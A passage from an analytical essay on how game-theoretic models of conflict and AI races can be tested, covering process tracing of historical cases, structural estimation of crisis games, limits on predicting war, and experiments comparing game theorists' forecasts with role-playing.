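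One of the more direct pieces of evidence even suggests a different mechanism. On December 20, 1916, Hans Peter Hanssen, a member of the German parliament, wrote in his diary that Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg's days in office were numbered unless he gave in on submarines. Bethmann Hollweg had opposed the submarine campaign as an all-or-nothing gamble. The diary implies that he would soon lose office for refusing to gamble, whereas leaders in the model lose office because the war ends badly.

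Goemans and Fey test their account against two standard explanations of risky behavior in war. The first is that Germany was signaling its resolve. But it had already started unrestricted submarine campaigns in 1915 and 1916 and backed down both times, so Britain could have learned little from a third. The second is that German leaders doubted Britain would keep any agreement. If so, they should have demanded territory that would help in a future war. They asked mainly for economic gains, and were willing to restore Belgium on conditions even though this would have made Germany harder to defend.

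A simpler explanation is that Germany's leaders expected the campaign to work. The *WW1 Unrestricted Submarine Warfare Reader* (2026) notes that their navy had estimated it would force Britain out of the war. If they believed those estimates, they would have seen the campaign as improving Germany's prospects on average, and their decision can be explained without a theory about leaders clinging to office. Goemans and Fey respond by citing Ludendorff, who said that he did not expect to bring England to its knees, despite the navy's promises. But he also said he certainly hoped shipping losses would make Britain ready for "a sensible peace", and it is unclear how likely he thought such a peace was.

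Some of the best quotations come from the memoirs of Ludendorff, Bethmann Hollweg and the Austrian foreign minister Ottokar Czernin, which appeared between 1919 and 1921. After the defeat, each had reasons to present the decision as a desperate last resort or as a risk he had warned about. Hindenburg's summary and Hanssen's diary date from the time of the decision, so they deserve more weight. Goemans and Fey say that one deliberately chosen case cannot replace a test on many.

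### China's entry into the Korean War

Measurement is a bigger problem in the second application. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and American-led United Nations forces defended it. On September 15 they landed at Inchon, behind North Korean lines, and shattered the invading army. In October they advanced north across the 38th parallel, the old border, and by late November they were at war with China. Many scholars think that China gave clear warnings and the Americans ignored them. Slantchev, in *Military Threats*, argues that the warnings were ambiguous and that by October even a clear one would have failed.

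In Slantchev's model, mobilizing troops is costly whether or not war follows, so it shows that a state is serious. Mobilization also improves the state's chances in a war. Slantchev measures each side's power by its troops in or near Korea and calculates what an open Chinese threat would have achieved at different dates.

| Date and source of the estimate | Chinese and North Korean troops | United Nations troops | Communist share | Chance that an open threat deters the Americans |
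|---|---|---|---|---|
| September, American estimate | 348,000 | 180,000 | 66% | 100% |
| September, actual | about 400,000 | 180,000 | 69% | 100% |
| October, American estimate | 300,000 | 230,000 | 57% | under 1% |
| October, actual | 400,000 | 230,000 | 64% | about 15% |

Lorentzen and colleagues object that other reasonable measures give different predictions. China had more than five million soldiers in all. If it could have drawn on them for Korea, American forces in Asia would have had to exceed two million to bring its share down to 70 percent. On Slantchev's figures, that is the level at which the Americans start to become deterrable in October, so on this measure China could have deterred them throughout. But China's army was mainly light infantry, and its enemy had far more aircraft and armored vehicles. On a measure that allowed for quality, China might not have been able to deter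 the Americans even in September. Slantchev says in a footnote that his logic survives if Chinese strength is marked down somewhat. But if each Chinese soldier counted as half, the September share on the American estimate would drop from 66 to about 55 percent, below the October figure.

His own results suggest that the troop count isn't the main reason for the reversal. He calculates that around the time of Inchon, a threat backed by 1.6 times as many troops as the enemy had, or about 62 percent of the total, would have worked more than 80 percent of the time. In October, a threat backed by a slightly larger share would have worked about 15 percent of the time. The difference must come from the other parameters he changed between the two dates. He lowered the Americans' estimate of how much China cared about Korea from "moderate" to "low", and raised the political damage to President Truman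 from backing down from "moderate" to "high". Both changes are plausible, but he already knew the outcome when he made them.

The documents support his conclusion better than the calculation does. On September 11 Truman approved a policy that allowed operations north of the parallel only if major Soviet or Chinese forces had not entered North Korea and neither power had announced or threatened intervention. On October 9 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told General MacArthur, the American commander, to keep fighting Chinese troops anywhere in Korea as long as he had a reasonable chance of success. These conditional orders record what a government meant to do in circumstances that had not yet arisen, which an observer could not learn from its behavior alone. For race models, the equivalent would be an instruction to slow a weapons program if intelligence showed that the rival had slowed its own.

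Even conditional orders leave room for argument. On October 3 Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel, but they crossed on October 7. Taken literally, the September policy should have stopped them. Slantchev replies that the Americans had good reason to think Zhou was bluffing, because the ambassador was considered unreliable and South Korean troops had already crossed without any Chinese response.

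### When leaders choose their words

In the Korean case, historians also have to interpret a telegram dated October 2, in which Mao Zedong tells Stalin that China is determined to intervene. Many studies treat it as proof that China had made up its mind. The only copy is in the Chinese archives. The Russian archives contain a report from the Soviet ambassador in Beijing that Mao said the Chinese leadership was too divided to send troops. Slantchev concludes that Mao apparently never sent the telegram, so it may have been a draft of one option.

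Silence can be just as misleading, because a lack of open threats fits both a government that has not decided to fight and one that has decided to and wants to win. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) describes the dilemma of a strong state in a crisis. Showing its strength could get it a better deal, but if war comes, it would rather surprise an overconfident opponent, so it may pretend to be weak. Chinese troops, for example, entered Korea at night and hid during the day, under orders to shoot stragglers who might give them away.

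Lorentzen and colleagues accept that speech is a strategic choice but do not think researchers should ignore it. A model can help researchers identify who had a reason to mislead whom, and some people speak more frankly after they leave office. Hans Blix, who led the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq, later admitted that he had obscured important information in his reports to the Security Council because he knew American preferences would probably decide the matter.

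A search for evidence is less informative when leaders have incentives to hide the truth. Suppose that leaders in the smoking-gun example would usually conceal their reasons, so that the chance of finding the revealing minute if the model is right is 0.05 instead of 0.3. Finding it now raises belief in the model from 0.5 to only 0.71, because the rival explanation accounts for a larger share of the chance of finding it. Not finding it lowers belief only to 0.49, so a failed search would hardly count against the model. Researchers who explain missing evidence by saying that leaders would have hidden it should therefore also claim less for the evidence they find.

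The same caution applies to records of technology races. The head of a weapons program who wants more money has a reason to say that the rival is close behind, whatever game the two countries are playing. A private note in which the head admits that the rival has fallen far behind and explains why the program should continue at full speed would be much more informative.

### Analytic Narratives and fitting a model to its case

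In *Analytic Narratives* (1998), Robert Bates, Avner Greif, Margaret Levi, Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and Barry Weingast try to combine game theory with history. Mongin (2018) describes the approach as an effort to reconcile historians' storytelling with economists' model-building. The book's cases run from medieval Genoa to the International Coffee Organization. In the chapter on Genoa, Greif uses a game between rival clans to explain how the city reduced its civil wars by hiring an outsider to govern it. The outsider had enough soldiers to deter either clan from attacking the other, but too few to seize power.

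The political theorist Jon Elster attacked the project in *Rational Choice History* (2000), a review subtitled "A Case of Excessive Ambition". Among other things, he objected that Bates and his co-authors assumed rational behavior and treated groups as single people. They defended their ambition in *Analytic Narratives Revisited* (2000). They wrote that advocates of rational choice models had long claimed to have much to say about behavior that can be counted and situations that recur many times, but the prevailing view was that such models should not be used to analyze big events.

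Lorentzen and colleagues think that Elster judged the models against an ideal of perfect agreement with the facts instead of against a better explanation. That is fair as a general complaint, but Elster's objection to treating groups as single people is strong in some cases, including the German one. If we replace the single German leader with a chancellor whom the generals can push out, the model fits Hanssen's diary better. It also gives the chancellor a different reason to consent, which would have applied even if he had expected the regime to survive a disappointing peace. This objection meets both halves of the rule Lorentzen and colleagues propose, though the generals' enthusiasm for the gamble would still need explaining.

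A further difficulty is that an analytic narrative builds a model to explain one episode. The model can be adjusted until it matches what happened, and the facts that guided the adjustments cannot then count as evidence for it. Lorentzen and colleagues distinguish this aim from their own, which is to find out whether an existing model, presented as general, applies to a case. Modelers who choose the parameters after reading the history blur the distinction. Slantchev says that he chose Korea to show how his model could clarify a disputed episode and that readers should not treat the chapter as a test.

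Selective reading of an archive has a similar effect, and the numbers from the smoking-gun example show how large it can be. Suppose a researcher searches for ten documents, and the chance of finding each is independently 0.3 if the model is right and 0.02 if the rival is. The researcher finds only one and quotes it. A reader who hears only about that document will raise their belief in the model from 0.5 to 0.94. A reader who also knows about the nine failed searches should instead lower it from 0.5 to 0.42, because about three of the documents should have turned up if the model were right.

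Researchers can guard against both problems by writing down the parameter values and the documents they expect before they open the archive, and by reporting every search, including those that found nothing. They should also give the rival explanation the same chance to be adjusted. None of this is possible for the records that inspired the model, so a race model built with the Manhattan Project in mind needs to be checked against papers its author had not seen, or against a different race.

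## The view that a model should be estimated from many cases

Checking a race model against more and more races eventually requires statistics. In July 2001, senior political scientists met to discuss what the US National Science Foundation's *The Empirical Implications of Theoretical Models (EITM) Workshop Report* calls a "schism" between colleagues who build mathematical models and colleagues who analyze data. One participant, Carl Simon, had reviewed two issues of the *American Political Science Review* from 1981 and two from 1998. Of the 34 articles, five were theoretical, 29 were empirical, and none combined the two. The workshop recommended that the Foundation spend up to $1 million in the next fiscal year on summer schools, conferences and research groups to bring the two sides together.

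Researchers in the resulting program, called EITM, solve a model, work out its comparative statics, and test these on data from many cases. To test the RAND game, they would collect rivalries that differed in how dangerous the technology seemed and check whether rivals held back more often when the shared harm was larger.

Clarke and Primo criticize this routine partly because it tests one simplified model with another. Curtis Signorino, a political scientist at their university, also noticed the gap between the two models, but thought researchers could close it by building the statistical model from the game.

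### Turning a game into a statistical model

Political scientists usually use a regression called logit, or the similar probit, to study yes-or-no outcomes such as war. The researcher gives each possible cause a weight, adds the weighted causes into a score, and converts the score into a probability. In the usual version, a cause that makes war more likely in one case makes it more likely in every case. Signorino (1999), in *Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict*, argued that this misrepresents choices that depend on what the decision-maker expects someone else to do.

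A game with two moves shows why. *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* (Signorino and Tarar 2006) uses a version in which an attacker threatens a smaller country that has a protector, the defender. If the attacker holds off, the status quo continues. If it attacks, the defender either fights, which means war, or capitulates.

With known payoffs, this game has a definite solution, so one crisis that ended differently would refute it. Signorino and Tarar avoid this by adding a random error to every payoff. Each player knows its own errors, but its opponent and the researcher know only how the errors are distributed. The solution then consists of probabilities. Let W, K and S stand for the measurable parts of the payoffs from war, capitulation and the status quo, with d for the defender and a for the attacker. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation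 of 1, the defender fights with probability

f = Φ[(W_d − K_d) / √2]

and the attacker, who takes f into account, attacks with probability

Φ[(f·W_a + (1 − f)·K_a − S_a) / √(f² + (1 − f)² + 1)]

where Φ converts a score into a probability using the bell curve. Multiplying the two gives the probability of war. The table applies these formulas to an attacker that values the status quo at 0, capitulation at 2 and war at −2. The defender values capitulation at 0, and only its payoff from war changes.

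| Defender's payoff from war | Defender fights if attacked | Attacker attacks | War | Capitulation | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2% | 92% | 2% | 90% | 8% |
| −1 | 24% | 79% | 19% | 60% | 21% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 76% | 21% | 16% | 5% | 79% |
| 3 | 98% | 8% | 8% | 0% | 92% |

War is most likely when the defender's resolve is moderate, because a defender with little resolve gives in and attackers usually leave a very determined one alone. An ordinary logit can't fit this rise and fall because its curve only goes up or only goes down.

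To estimate the game, a researcher replaces the invented payoffs with weighted sums of measurable quantities, such as troop ratios and trade. A computer then searches for the weights that make the outcomes of all the crises, taken together, most probable. In the table, for example, war had a probability of 25 percent if the defender's payoff from war was 0, and 8 percent if it was 3. A crisis that ended in war therefore favors weights that imply the lower payoff by about three to one. This method, called structural estimation, infers a game's parameters by assuming that the observed choices were equilibrium play.

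*Strategic Misspecification in Regression Models* (Signorino and Yilmaz, 2003) shows how badly an ordinary regression can go wrong. Signorino and Yilmaz generated 2,000 imaginary crises from a similar game, ran a logit on the attackers' decisions, and repeated this 2,000 times. The defender's payoff from war affected those decisions by construction, but the logit's average estimate of its effect was zero. A resolute defender discourages an attacker that would rather see the defender capitulate than fight, but encourages an attacker that prefers war. The simulation contained equal numbers of both kinds, so the two effects canceled. More data would not have corrected the error, because it comes from the regression's functional form.

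Real attackers are unlikely to be split so evenly, and few can have preferred a war to getting what they wanted without one. The simulation also generated its data from the game, so it shows what goes wrong with logit if the game is correct, but it isn't evidence that governments play the game.

Signorino and Tarar fitted their version to 58 real crises between 1885 and 1983. It matches the outcome in 93 percent of them and the attacker's decision in over 96 percent. Guessing that nobody ever attacks would get the attacker's decision right in 59 percent. But the close fit is not very impressive, because Signorino and Tarar estimated 21 numbers from those 58 crises, after dropping variables that were not statistically significant, and then measured the fit on the same crises.

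Oddly, Signorino and Tarar also find that a military alliance between the defender and the threatened country seems to make war more attractive to the attacker. They suspect that this comes from how crises enter the data. An attacker that expects the defender to fight will start a crisis only if it is ready for war, and attackers that the alliance deterred never appear in the data. Data on technology races would have the same problem if they left out countries that could have raced but didn't.

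### Audience costs without a stand-in

Signorino and Tarar also found that democracies were more likely to fight for a threatened partner. They suggest that this could be due to audience costs, the domestic penalty a leader is said to face for making a public threat and then backing down. Nobody can observe this penalty when leaders avoid it by standing firm. Most researchers had therefore used a country's level of democracy as a stand-in, so they could not check whether democracies have higher audience costs.

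In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) estimate audience costs separately for each country, without using its type of government. Their game has no final month, and in every month a pair of countries is in one of three states: peace (1), crisis (2) or war (3). Each country chooses a peaceful action (1), a threat or similar step (2), or an attack (3), without seeing the other's choice. The next month's state has the same number as the more hostile of the two actions, so either country can start a war alone, but the pair returns to peace only if both choose peaceful actions.

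Apart from a random error like Signorino's, country i's payoff in a month against country j is

u = x·β(s) + z·κ(a_i) + α_i·[a_j ≥ s > a_i] + γ(s)·[a_i > 1 and a_j > 1]

where s is the current state, a_i and a_j are the two actions, and each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is the value of being in that state with that opponent, which depends on their trade, military strength and levels of democracy. The second is the cost of the action itself. The third is the audience cost, α_i, which a country pays if it backs down in a dispute while its opponent keeps up or raises the level of hostility. It applies to both sides, whoever made the first threat. The last term allows hostility by one country to make hostility by the other more or less attractive.

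The data cover 179 pairs of countries over the 180 months from 1993 to 2007. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco included only pairs that had at least one recorded military incident, and counted any attack as war. Even so, about 95 percent of the months were peaceful. The estimates depend mostly on how often a country starts disputes and how often it backs down once it is in one.

The estimates could have taken either sign, but every country's indicated a penalty for backing down. The penalty was larger on average in democracies, but its correlation with a standard democracy score was only 0.18. Belarus and Turkmenistan, both autocracies, had substantial penalties, and South Korea's was about as small as North Korea's. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that voters give their leaders more latitude when the country faces a long-standing rival.

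They then calculated what would happen in each pair if one country's audience costs rose slightly. The table counts every pair twice, once from each country's side.

| Effect of raising one country's audience costs | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| It stands firm more often | 78% |
| Its opponent backs down more often | 75% |
| It starts more disputes | 81% |
| Its opponent starts fewer disputes | 84% |
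| The pair is at peace more of the time | 65% |

A country that would face a heavy penalty for backing down is more likely to stand firm, and its opponent knows this. The country has more reason to start disputes because it can expect to win more of them, but its opponent also becomes more cautious. In most pairs of countries, the second effect is larger. Raising both countries' penalties together makes peace more common in 80 percent of pairs. For North and South Korea, raising both by about two units increases the share of time at peace by about 8 percentage points. Lebanon and Israel are an exception. Raising Lebanon's penalty by one unit lowers the probability of peace by 10 percentage points, because the two countries start fewer disputes but take longer to end them.

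These percentages, including the 81 percent of cases in which higher audience costs lead to more disputes, were calculated from the estimated game rather than observed, and Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco themselves call this exercise "theoretical". Earlier studies using ordinary regressions found that higher audience costs make countries more cautious. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco reply that these regressions miss how opponents adjust. Their objection is a good reason to distrust the earlier result, but someone who doubts that governments play this game has little reason to accept the new one.

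The parameter may also measure something other than its name suggests, because it captures any extra reason not to back down first, including worry about what foreign governments will think. So the estimates cannot show whether domestic audiences punish leaders, a claim that scholars also dispute on historical grounds.

### What the method takes for granted

Structural estimation ties the statistics closely to the theory, but it does so by putting assumptions about behavior and equilibrium directly into the statistical model, as *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) acknowledges. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco assume that a country's audience costs are the same against every opponent and do not change in 15 years. They also assume that an attack costs a country the same whomever it attacks, apart from the separate value of being at war with that opponent. They could not estimate how much governments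 care about the future, so they fixed the value of next month's payoff at 0.9 of this month's. At that rate, governments give a payoff twelve months away only 28 percent of the weight of one today, which seems very impatient for a study of long-term peace.

Relaxing such assumptions greatly increases the number of quantities to estimate. Each pair of countries already requires 18 to describe what the two expect from each action in each state. Letting only the country that started a dispute incur audience costs would have added 2,148 more across the whole dataset.

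A researcher can still compare two games by fitting both to the same cases and seeing which makes the record more probable. This would be a fair way to choose between the RAND game and a rival model, but it would not show whether both were badly wrong.

Two rivalries with identical payoffs can end in opposite ways if the game has several equilibria, as the RAND game does with a harm of 15. A researcher who sees one race and one case of restraint could conclude either that the payoffs differed or that they were the same and the rivals settled into different equilibria. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco deal with this ambiguity by assuming that each pair of rivals stayed in a single equilibrium for all 180 months, and they use a computer to find the equilibrium that fits best.

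They calculate the effect of higher audience costs by following that equilibrium as the parameter changes, which works for small changes. But anyone who thinks the AI race is a coordination game wants to know how to get from mutual racing to mutual restraint. That is a jump from one equilibrium to another, which estimates of this kind don't cover.

Datasets also rarely record players' beliefs, so structural estimation assumes that each player's expectations about the other are right on average. Suppose a government in the RAND game believed the harm was 15 but thought there was only an even chance that its rival was holding back. It would accelerate, because the expected harm of 7.5 is less than the gain of 12. If the rival was in fact holding back, a researcher who assumed the government knew this would conclude that it put the harm below 12, and would mistake its error about the rival for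 indifference to the danger. The minutes and letters used in process tracing could correct this, which is a good reason to combine the two methods.

### Gartzke's limit on prediction

Even with perfect data and the right game, some outcomes may be partly unpredictable. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) starts from James Fearon's explanation of war in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). War is costly, so two governments that knew each other's strength and resolve could usually find a settlement both preferred to fighting. They may fail to find one because each has private information and a reason to bluff.

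Suppose two states are dividing $100, and each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war. War would cost state A $20. It would cost state B between $0 and $50, with every amount equally likely, and only B knows its cost. A makes one demand, and B accepts it or fights. A's best demand is $65. B then gets $35 by accepting, or $50 minus its costs by fighting, so it fights if its costs are below $15. The chance of war is 30 percent.

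If A had seen any sign that B's costs were low, it would have demanded less. A's demand already reflects everything A could use to predict war, so whether war breaks out depends on what A could not see. Gartzke therefore writes that "War is literally in the 'error term.'" A researcher who knows only what A knew can say that the chance of war is 30 percent, but not which crises will end in war.

Gartzke concluded that case studies were especially poorly suited to testing the theory. If the conditions for war are present and war does not follow, the theory may still be right, so a few contrary cases cannot refute it. Large samples seemed more promising because Gartzke calculated, incorrectly, that states in this situation should fight about half the time. *Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke 2003) shows that the chance of war depends on one state's costs and on the range of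 the other's possible costs. Researchers can measure neither well, so they don't know what share of crises should end in war if the theory is right.

Comparative statics can fail for the same reason. Raising A's costs from $10 to $20 makes war less likely if nothing else changes. But if B's highest possible cost also rises from $20 to $50, the chance of war rises from 25 to 30 percent. A researcher who could see only A's costs would conclude that the theory predicted the wrong direction.

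The argument applies only to wars that begin because of private information, and only if governments are right on average. If they regularly overestimated how much their opponents would concede, an outsider who knew this could predict some wars that the governments did not expect. The argument also does not apply directly to the RAND game, where both countries know the payoffs and may still accelerate. It matters more for models in which an AI rivalry ends in sabotage or war because one side misjudged what the other would tolerate.

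### How many races would be enough

To estimate an AI race model, a researcher would need data on many rivalries over dangerous technologies, including some in which both countries could have raced and did not. The rivalries would have to differ in the size of the shared harm, the gap between first and second place, and how much haste improved a country's chances of winning. The data would also have to show when each government chose its pace and what it could see of its rival at the time.

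No such dataset is in prospect. Emery-Xu and colleagues had four episodes. Suppose we had ten comparable races, five with a high shared harm and five with a low one, and that rivals actually hold back 60 percent of the time when the harm is high and 30 percent when it is low. That difference is large enough to matter to policymakers, but a standard test (Fisher's exact test at the 5 percent level) would detect it only about one time in twelve. Detecting it four times in five would take more than 80 races. Failing to find an effect in ten races would therefore be almost no evidence against the model.

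A significant result in the right direction would also be misleading, because it would greatly exaggerate the true difference of 30 percentage points. With five races in each group, the test can reach significance only if the groups differ by at least 80 points, for example if rivals held back in four of the high-harm races and none of the low-harm ones. These figures assume that the researcher could sort the races by harm without error.

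Dividing each race into months or years, as Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco do with disputes, produces more observations but not more rivalries. Their method becomes more reliable the longer it follows the same pairs, provided the payoffs and the equilibrium stay the same. That condition is doubtful in a technology race, where the prize gets closer and governments learn more about the danger. Even their dataset of more than 32,000 monthly observations averages only about eight months of dispute per pair.

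Some parts of a race model may be easier to estimate than the whole. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* suggests requiring a structural model to match a well-established causal effect. For AI, researchers might measure how much companies shorten safety testing when a competitor releases a new system, since companies release systems far more often than states race for new weapons. This would help estimate how competition affects caution among companies, but not how much a government values being first. Modelers who want a number for that have to take it from outside estimates or choose it themselves.

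## The view that formal models forecast too poorly to rely on

Critics can also judge game theory by comparing its users' forecasts with what happened, which doesn't require estimating any parameters. In the 1990s, sceptics complained mainly that modelers rarely tested their theories in ways that could prove them wrong. Since 2002, they have also been able to cite experiments in which game theorists forecast real conflicts no better than students did.

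### Untested models and after-the-fact theories

Green and Shapiro (1994), in *Pathologies of rational choice theory*, examined rational choice theory, which includes game theory and explains politics by assuming that people choose the best means to their ends. They looked at topics where it was supposed to have succeeded, including collective action, political parties and prisoner's dilemmas. Johnson (1996), a critical reviewer, quotes their complaint of a "curious disjunction" between elaborate theories and few successful applications. Green and Shapiro blamed much of this on bad research habits, such as designing weak tests and developing a theory after seeing the facts.

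Voting is a standard example. Suppose that one vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, and that going to the polls costs a voter the equivalent of $10. A self-interested person should then vote only if their preferred result is worth more than $100 million to them, yet millions of people vote. Some theorists responded by adding the satisfaction of doing one's duty to the voter's payoff. The theory then fits high turnout, but it would fit low turnout just as well if the theorists assumed a weaker sense of duty.

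Race models can be repaired in the same way. A modeler who found that two past rivals had held back could raise the value for harm in the RAND game until the game allowed restraint. The only evidence for the new value would be the behavior it was meant to explain.

*The Rational Choice Controversy*, edited by Jeffrey Friedman (1996), collects thirteen essays on Green and Shapiro's book, along with their rejoinder. Some contributors argued that, by Green and Shapiro's standards, hardly anyone in political science had made an empirical contribution. They may be right, but that doesn't make after-the-fact repairs to models any more convincing.

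Stephen Walt's *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?* (1999) extended the dispute to security studies, the field that covers arms races and deterrence. Walt judged theories by their precision and consistency, their originality, and their fit with the evidence. He granted that mathematics helps make theories precise and consistent, but argued that recent models had produced few new hypotheses and that modelers had mostly not tested them carefully. In his view, the models had become more technical without becoming more insightful, and had "relatively little to say about contemporary security issues". He contrasted them with the work of Thomas Schelling, who used simple games as illustrations and warned against treating strategy as a branch of mathematics. The RAND game is closer to Schelling's style, so Walt's complaint about needless complexity mostly doesn't apply to it, though his complaint about testing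 does.

Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow, two of the modelers Walt criticized, replied in *Sorting Through the Wealth of Notions* that he had underrated consistency. They pointed out that any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, so no evidence can count against a theory that contains a contradiction. One of their examples of what formal work had found concerns Schelling's argument that two nuclear powers might each attack for fear that the other was about to. Robert Powell showed that this argument depends on an unstated assumption that neither side can end the crisis by giving up what is at stake. If either can, nuclear war in the model happens only by accident.

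Some of Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow's examples include tests. Woosang Kim and Morrow found that periods when a rising power catches up with a declining one are not especially dangerous, and that the speed of the rise does not affect the risk of war. In another study, Morrow found that American presidents were more likely to offer the Soviet Union significant arms control concessions when the economy threatened their re-election. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow also cite a mistake of their own, a surprising equilibrium that turned out to be a mathematical error. Readers could find it because all the assumptions were written out.

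These examples refute the charge that modelers never test anything, but they do not show that the models can forecast, because the researchers already knew the outcomes of the events they were explaining. In his article, Walt chose not to compare formal theory with other methods, so even a reader who accepts all his criticisms doesn't know whether an adviser would do better with another method.

The dispute has since become less heated. Hindmoor (2010), in *'Major Combat Operations Have Ended'?*, writes that attitudes to rational choice deeply divided political science in the 1990s, and attributes the easing of the dispute to later changes in how practitioners use and defend the approach.

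### Game theorists against role-playing students

Kesten Green (2002) made the missing comparison in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*. He first looked for existing evidence that game theory could forecast real conflicts. He wrote to 474 addresses, mostly those of game theorists, and got 18 replies, several of them automatic and none containing substantive evidence. Steven Brams, who had applied game theory to Northern Ireland, wrote that his predictions had "for the most part been borne out by events", but that was his own assessment.

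Green then sent descriptions of five real conflicts to 558 game theorists. One was between Dutch artists and their government over financial support, and another was between American football players and team owners over revenue. Most of the descriptions disguised the parties. Green asked the game theorists to choose the most likely decision in each conflict from a short list. Twenty-one returned forecasts, and a year later Green sent them a sixth conflict, a pay dispute between nurses and their managers. The game theorists made 99 usable forecasts in all. Students read the same material and chose from the same lists using their own judgment.

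Other students acted out the conflicts, a method Green later called simulated interaction. Each was given one role, such as union negotiator, and told to stay in character. The groups met, bargained and improvised, often for up to an hour, and each group's decision counted as its forecast. The forecast came from the students' responses to one another, so none of them had to work out what the real parties would do.

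Averaged over the six conflicts, the game theorists were right 37 percent of the time, the students using their judgment 28 percent, and the role-players 64 percent. Picking at random would have been right 27 percent of the time. The game theorists' modest lead over the students and chance depends on one case, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products. The game theorists got it right 84 percent of the time, but the opposing party, the drug's consumers, took no part, so the board had no opponent to anticipate. When J. Scott Armstrong (2002) removed this case in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, the game theorists were right 28 percent of the time, the students 27 percent, and the role-players 61 percent, with chance at 28 percent.

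Paul Goodwin, and separately Ido Erev and colleagues, objected that some kinds of conflict might suit game theorists better than others. To find out which, Green looked at five studies that had used game theory to forecast real conflicts. The studies dealt with civil unrest, responses to a new competitor, shared resources, and repeated dealings among a few parties that knew each other well. He added three conflicts that fitted these descriptions: an employee's grievance over pay, a takeover battle between telephone companies, and a 1975 dispute in which Iraq and Syria nearly went to war over the water of the Euphrates. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combines these three with the five earlier conflicts that involved interaction. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

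| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgment | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Football pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance sales through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel plant investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Euphrates water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
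| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players beat the game theorists on all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by chance about once in 256 attempts. Combining forecasts widened the gap, with the role-players' most common answer right for seven of the eight conflicts and the game theorists' right for three.

Game theorists and students did equally well on average, but the game theorists did better on five of the eight conflicts. All seven game theorists who tried the takeover got it wrong, which erased most of their advantage. Eight conflicts are too few to rule out a modest benefit from knowing game theory, but the results give no sign of a large one. Game theorists with less than five years' experience were right 38 percent of the time, and the rest were right 29 percent of the time. Game theorists who spent longer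 on a conflict did no better.

The game theorists averaged 39 percent on the three conflicts chosen to suit them, up from 26 percent on the earlier five. But the students averaged 38 percent on the same three, so the new conflicts may have been easier.

Different versions of the study report slightly different totals. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, a working paper (Green 2004), reports 102 forecasts by game theorists (31 percent right), 357 by students (32 percent) and 105 from simulated interactions (62 percent). The 102 are the original 99 forecasts, minus 19 for the drug company, plus 22 for the new conflicts. The journal version has 101, because Green dropped an ambiguous answer about the artists' protest, and it has 354 student forecasts, of which 31 percent were right. Green also began counting a hedged answer about the supermarket deal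 as half right, which lowered the game theorists' score on that conflict from 31 to 23 percent. These differences don't change the result. The averages give every conflict equal weight, however many people forecast it. Pooling all the forecasts gives about 29 percent for both game theorists and students, and 63 percent for simulated interactions.

### Did the game theorists use game theory?

The most serious objection is that the experiments may have tested game theorists rather than game theory. Participants in the first study spent nearly 40 minutes on each conflict, including 10 minutes of reading, and Green acknowledges that there is no evidence they built formal models. He asked them how they reached their answers, and five economics students rated the replies for signs that the person had applied game theory, giving an average of 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 10.

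These ratings are weak evidence in game theory's favor. Forecasts were right 48 percent of the time when the reply showed at least some knowledge of the theory (a rating of 3 or more), and 33 percent of the time otherwise. But only 33 forecasts were in the first group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was smaller, 42 percent to 37, when forecasts were grouped by their ratings for applying the theory.

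Green answers that he defined game theory as what game theorists do when someone gives them a practical forecasting problem. If experts who knew he was testing their methods chose not to build a model, they presumably thought it would not help or would not be worth the effort. This is a fair answer for a manager considering hiring a game theorist, but it is less relevant to a published model like RAND's, which took far longer than 40 minutes to develop and has every payoff written down.

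Many game theorists would not take part. Of the 90 who gave a reason, 72 said they were too busy. Six thought the problems were not suitable for game theory, and one of them wrote that it could explain some phenomena but could not predict real outcomes. Four wanted more information, such as what the parties preferred. Their request is reasonable, because a game without payoffs can't be solved, but a government facing a rival in an AI race would lack the same information.

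Armstrong argues that the design favored the game theorists. They had volunteered and knew that their names would appear in print, while many of the students were simply in class that day. But he was not a neutral judge. He had been studying role-playing for years, four of the first six conflicts came from his own research, and he had promised Green that the journal would publish the paper if it dealt reasonably with the reviewers' concerns. He suggested that someone who believed in game theory should repeat the study, and Green also said in his reply to the commentators, *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), that such a replication would be valuable.

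The answer lists are a further limitation because researchers wrote six of the eight after the conflicts were over, so each of those six included roughly what had happened. Someone forecasting an AI race has no such list and may fail to think of the actual outcome. This would lower the accuracy of game theorists and role-players alike, so it casts more doubt on the 62 percent than on the ranking.

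Green also tested structured analogies, a method that uses history directly. Experts list past conflicts that resemble the new one, rate how similar each is, and match its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new conflict. Someone else then turns the ratings into a forecast by a fixed rule. In Green's 2003 thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, these forecasts were right 45 percent of the time. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, report 46 percent, against 32 percent for experts using unaided judgment. Experts who could think of at least two analogies, and had direct experience of the closest one, were right 60 percent of the time.

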